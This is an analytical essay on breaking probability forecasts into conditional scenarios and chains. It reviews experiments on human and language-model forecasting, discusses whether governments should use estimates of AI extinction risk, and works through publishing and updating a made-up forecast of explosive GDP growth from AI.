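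*Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) criticizes earlier analyses for assuming that forecasters judge each scenario equally well however many there are. Using more realistic models of how precision changes with the number of scenarios, the paper finds that splitting a forecast never helps in some cases, always helps in others, and sometimes helps only near some best number of scenarios.

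Direct estimates have errors too, so a chain with a typical error of 50% is a big improvement on a guess that is usually wrong by a factor of ten. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives a general formula for the random error of a probability built from parts and compares it with the error of a direct estimate. Random error is the kind that would change if the same person answered again next week. A forecaster who is too excited about AI every week has a bias, and averaging over scenarios won't remove it.

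### Experiments with people

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) is the most direct test of splitting a probability estimate into conditional parts. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions in two experiments, sometimes directly and sometimes by way of a related event. For example, to judge whether one foreign city is larger than another, a student might first estimate the probability that the first is a national capital, then the probability that it is larger if it is a capital and if it isn't. The answers built from parts were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire.

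Part of the benefit came from canceling random errors, and part from making answers less extreme. The student in the example might have said 95% if asked directly. But if the student gives a 70% chance that the city is a capital, a 95% chance that it is larger if it is a capital, and a 60% chance if it isn't, the total is 84.5%. Moderating answers this way helps people who are overconfident, but it could make the forecasts worse for someone whose direct answers are already too close to 50%.

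Chains did less well with real forecasts. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) had 36 people forecast real events, including compound events in which several things had to happen. They also calculated the compound probabilities from the same people's probabilities for the parts. The calculated forecasts were no better *calibrated* than the direct ones: events given a 70% probability, for example, came no closer to happening 70% of the time. They were also no better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't.

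In the same study, people whose probabilities were more coherent were not reliably more accurate, so passing a consistency check is little evidence that someone is right. Also, 29 of the 36 people were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. That counts against assigning shares by odds alone, although comparing two scenarios is a somewhat different task from giving the odds of a single event.

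However, people can be very bad at estimating the probability of a chain directly. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the probability that three spinners would all stop in their black sectors. The correct answers were 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%, depending on sector size. Fewer than half consistently gave an answer no higher than the probability for the least likely spinner, and the group as a whole greatly overestimated the chance of all three. Even those who respected that limit gave answers that were too high for the smallest probabilities. Multiplying would have given the exact answer, but only because the sector sizes were visible and the spinners were independent, two advantages that someone forecasting AI doesn't have.

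MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied when multiplying helps. They randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. The table gives the typical error for seven of the ten quantities, as the factor by which people were too high or too low (a factor of 1 would be exact).

| Quantity | Correct answer | Error of direct estimates | Error of estimates from parts |
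|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat the world grows in a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

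Multiplying estimates of the parts improved accuracy for five of the six very large numbers in the experiment, although the improvement was statistically clear for only three. It reduced accuracy for three of the four small numbers, most of all for the number of Argentine immigrants. One part of that problem was the US population, which the researchers had expected people to know, but the median answer was off by a factor of two.

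MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that multiplying estimates of the parts is worthwhile when people have little idea of the answer, the answer is extreme, and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. They also warned about errors in the same direction, since two parts that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. By analogy, multiplying should help most with probabilities so small that people can't tell one in a thousand from one in a million. It should help less when someone's direct estimate is 40%, because the true probability can be at most 2.5 times as high.

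The last condition is hard to check in advance, because parts can feel easier to estimate without being easier. In *Divide and conquer*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for probability distributions for quantities found in almanacs. Some estimated each quantity directly, some used parts chosen by the experimenters, and some chose their own parts. The subjects said the parts were easier, as MacGregor and Armstrong note, but neither kind of decomposition significantly improved the accuracy of their middle estimates or the calibration of their distributions. Direct estimates tended to be too low, while estimates from parts tended to be too high. Many true values fell above the 99th percentile of the direct distributions, and many fell below the 1st percentile of the distributions built from parts.

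MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends using parts only when people can estimate them "more accurately or more confidently" than the total. The experiment by Henrion and colleagues suggests that confidence is a poor guide. The review also recommends breaking up the same problem in several ways and combining the results into one estimate. That advice is safer because two chains with different stages are less likely to share errors.

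### A test on language models

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions help language models forecast. In their first study, four models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events between the end of the models' training data and the end of 2024. Each model got a plain request for a probability and 37 variations on it, including one that told the model to break the event into parts.

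The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Compared with the plain request, asking the model to break events into parts made the score 0.007 worse, and asking for a rough calculation from estimated components made it 0.008 worse. Both differences could be chance. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which the model starts from a probability and adjusts it for each piece of evidence, made the score 0.03 worse, which was very unlikely to be chance.

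With that last prompt, the models' answers were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 points for the plain request. Moving away from 50% improves the score only if the models have good reasons for it. By contrast, the students' extra steps made their answers less extreme.

The test has little bearing on what current systems could do. The four models date from 2024, and their average scores of between 0.21 and 0.23 were only slightly better than always answering 50%. A second study included two early reasoning models, and again no prompt reliably helped. Some questions, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer in a week, also couldn't be usefully broken into parts. And with a prompt alone, the model has to do all the work in a single answer. A forecasting agent could instead research each part separately and combine the probabilities in code, but that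 is a different method and needs its own test.

### From quiz questions to 2040

Errors combine the same way in any subject, and a chain is never more probable than its least probable stage. But the size of the improvement in these experiments probably doesn't carry over to AI scenarios. Someone who can't guess the number of car accidents in a year may still know roughly how many drivers there are and how often they crash. In a forecast for 2040, the parts may be as hard to estimate as the whole, because nobody has comparable knowledge of how an economy grows after many firms acquire a system that can do months of research unaided.

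People who assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises reached overall estimates ranging from one in five million to 69%. Estimates that far apart can't all be close to right, so a sensible set of premises doesn't by itself make a forecast accurate.

Researchers could run a more relevant experiment by collecting a few hundred questions about AI that will have answers within two years, randomly assigning forecasters to answer each question directly or by combining estimates for its parts, and scoring both groups. This would test the method on AI questions, but not on forecasts more than two years ahead.

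Until then, forecasters can reasonably expect a split into a few well-chosen scenarios to improve accuracy modestly, and a long chain to improve it only if the direct estimate is little more than a guess. A forecaster who has time for only one of the two should probably choose the split.

### Should governments use these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past cases, as a car insurer does, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts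 show how frequency falls with size, but no such theory covers technology and politics. The third is to offer a personal judgment and ask the skeptic to trust it.

People's estimates of AI risk differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero.

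A good record on other questions isn't enough to decide whose forecast to trust, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but rounds anything below 1% up to 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

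That figure overstates the problem. The second forecaster's caution worsens their score by only about one three-millionth of a point per question, and a difference that small takes a trillion questions to outweigh the luck of getting easier or harder ones. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So researchers could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks if they tested for it. They still couldn't show that someone who is good at judging rare floods and bank failures is also good at judging extinction by AI.

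Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is political: a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. If it forbids companies to release AI models for anyone to download, "forecasters say 3%" gives those companies no reasons to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in research or private decisions.

Building the forecast from parts meets some of this demand. Officials can publish and defend each part separately, and a company can challenge the one it thinks is wrong. But if the crucial part is itself a hunch, such as the chance that humanity permanently loses control after a trillion-dollar disaster, the government has only made the hunch easier to see.

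Sarma and colleagues want officials to prepare for plausible and consequential scenarios without first agreeing on the odds. They add that preparing for a demanding scenario often produces tools that work in easier ones. They want agencies to write plans for the early arrival of AGI and to decide in advance which events would make them reassess, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or AI automating more than half of AI research. They also base the timing of each policy on its own evidence, so help for workers can wait for observed changes in the labor market.

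This is good advice for an agency with many possible plans and little to lose by preparing one more. But to choose a trigger, the agency has to judge that the serious outcome is much more likely after the event than before it, and that requires at least rough estimates of two conditional probabilities.

Defenders of numerical forecasts argue that every decision implies a probability, whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $200 billion of damage if a particular accident happened. It is worth the money if the accident's probability is above 0.5%. A minister who understands these figures and still refuses to pay, with no better use for the money, is acting as if the probability were lower. Writing the number down lets other people challenge it.

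The argument is sound, but it often requires only knowing which side of a policy's threshold the probability is on, not a precise forecast. If a policy against extinction risk is worthwhile above 0.1%, the median expert and the median superforecaster both support it, despite their eightfold disagreement. If the threshold is 5%, neither does. Their dispute matters only for policies with thresholds between 0.38% and 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that both medians may be too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or take up forecasting. A cautious official would therefore want the forecast to exceed the threshold by a wide margin, and by a wider one for a ban than for a cheap, reversible policy such as funding better monitoring of AI systems.

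Their objection is also much weaker for outcomes other than extinction. Economists have long records of growth rates, and by the end of 2032 everyone will know whether the breakthrough in the invented example happened. A finance ministry can use a forecast like that as one input to its plans if it can see how the forecaster reached the number.

### What to publish

A reader needs enough information to recalculate the forecast and disagree with a particular part of it. For the invented example, this information fits in a short table.

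| Item | What the forecaster publishes |
|---|---|
| Outcome | In at least one year up to 2040, US real GDP is more than 10% higher than the year before and more than 10% above its previous peak |
| Breakthrough | By the end of 2032, an AI system exists that completes months-long research projects unaided: 40% |
| Shares given the breakthrough | Many firms have it 50%, one or two firms hold it 30%, governments restrict it 15%, anything else 5% |
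| Growth in each case | 30%, 20%, 5% and 10%; without the breakthrough, 1% |
| Total from the parts | 9.5% |
| Direct estimate, written down first | 15% |
| Range | 3.3% to 22.8% |

The full definitions belong next to the table, including the questions a judge would ask to label the sub-scenarios. The range also needs an explanation. Here it comes from varying the probability of the breakthrough together with the probability of growth if many firms have the system, so it is not an interval with a 90% chance of containing the right answer. In a headline, "about 10%" is precise enough, but the parts should keep their original figures so that readers can reproduce the total.

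A reader who sees only the calculated 9.5% will assume that the forecaster fully believes it. The forecaster should therefore publish the direct estimate too, even though it is uncomfortable to show that their intuition and calculation disagree. If they later settle on a figure in between, they should add it as a third number and explain the change.

### Revising the forecast

A forecast built from parts is easy to update, because most news affects only one or two of them. If the forecaster learns only that the breakthrough has happened, the probability of explosive growth rises from 9.5% to 22.25%. If they then learn that governments have restricted the system, it falls to 5%. Neither update requires a new judgment, because the forecaster made the conditional estimates in advance.

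A news report that the system exists will usually also include who built it and when. An earlier arrival leaves more time for growth before the deadline, so the forecaster should treat the 22.25% as a starting point and adjust it for this and any other details in the report.

News often makes one scenario more likely without establishing which one is true. Suppose the breakthrough has happened and the White House orders a security review of the system. The forecaster applies Bayes' rule by estimating how likely that order would be in each sub-scenario, multiplying each estimate by the sub-scenario's previous probability, and dividing each product by the sum of the products.

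| Sub-scenario | Old share | Probability of the review | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many firms have the system | 50% | 10% | 5% | 20.8% |
| One or two firms hold it | 30% | 20% | 6% | 25.0% |
| Governments restrict it | 15% | 80% | 12% | 50.0% |
| Anything else | 5% | 20% | 1% | 4.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 24% | 100% |

With the new shares, the probability of explosive growth is

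(20.8% × 30%) + (25% × 20%) + (50% × 5%) + (4.2% × 10%) = 14.2%.

The calculation assumes that the review affects growth only by changing who is likely to end up with the system. If the review would also delay investment, the forecaster has to lower the growth probabilities too. If three newspapers report the same order, the forecaster should apply the rule only once, because the second and third reports add almost no new information.

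Time passing without a breakthrough is also evidence. Suppose the forecast gave the breakthrough a 40% chance of happening by 2032, including a 10% chance of happening before the end of 2028, and 2028 ends without it. The probability of a breakthrough by 2032 falls to 30/90, or 33.3%, and the total falls to 8.1% even if nothing else changes. The growth probabilities should probably fall as well, since any breakthrough will now come later and have less time to affect growth. Forecasters easily miss this kind of revision because no news prompts it, so it makes sense to schedule it, for example every January.

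Some news fits none of the scenarios well. If a developer builds the system and then withdraws it after an accident, that future falls under "anything else" according to the judge's questions, but the forecaster guessed 10% for growth there without thinking about withdrawals. Writing a new partition is then better than continuing to adjust the old one. The old version should stay public, with its date, so that readers can tell whether the forecaster's views changed or only the questions did.
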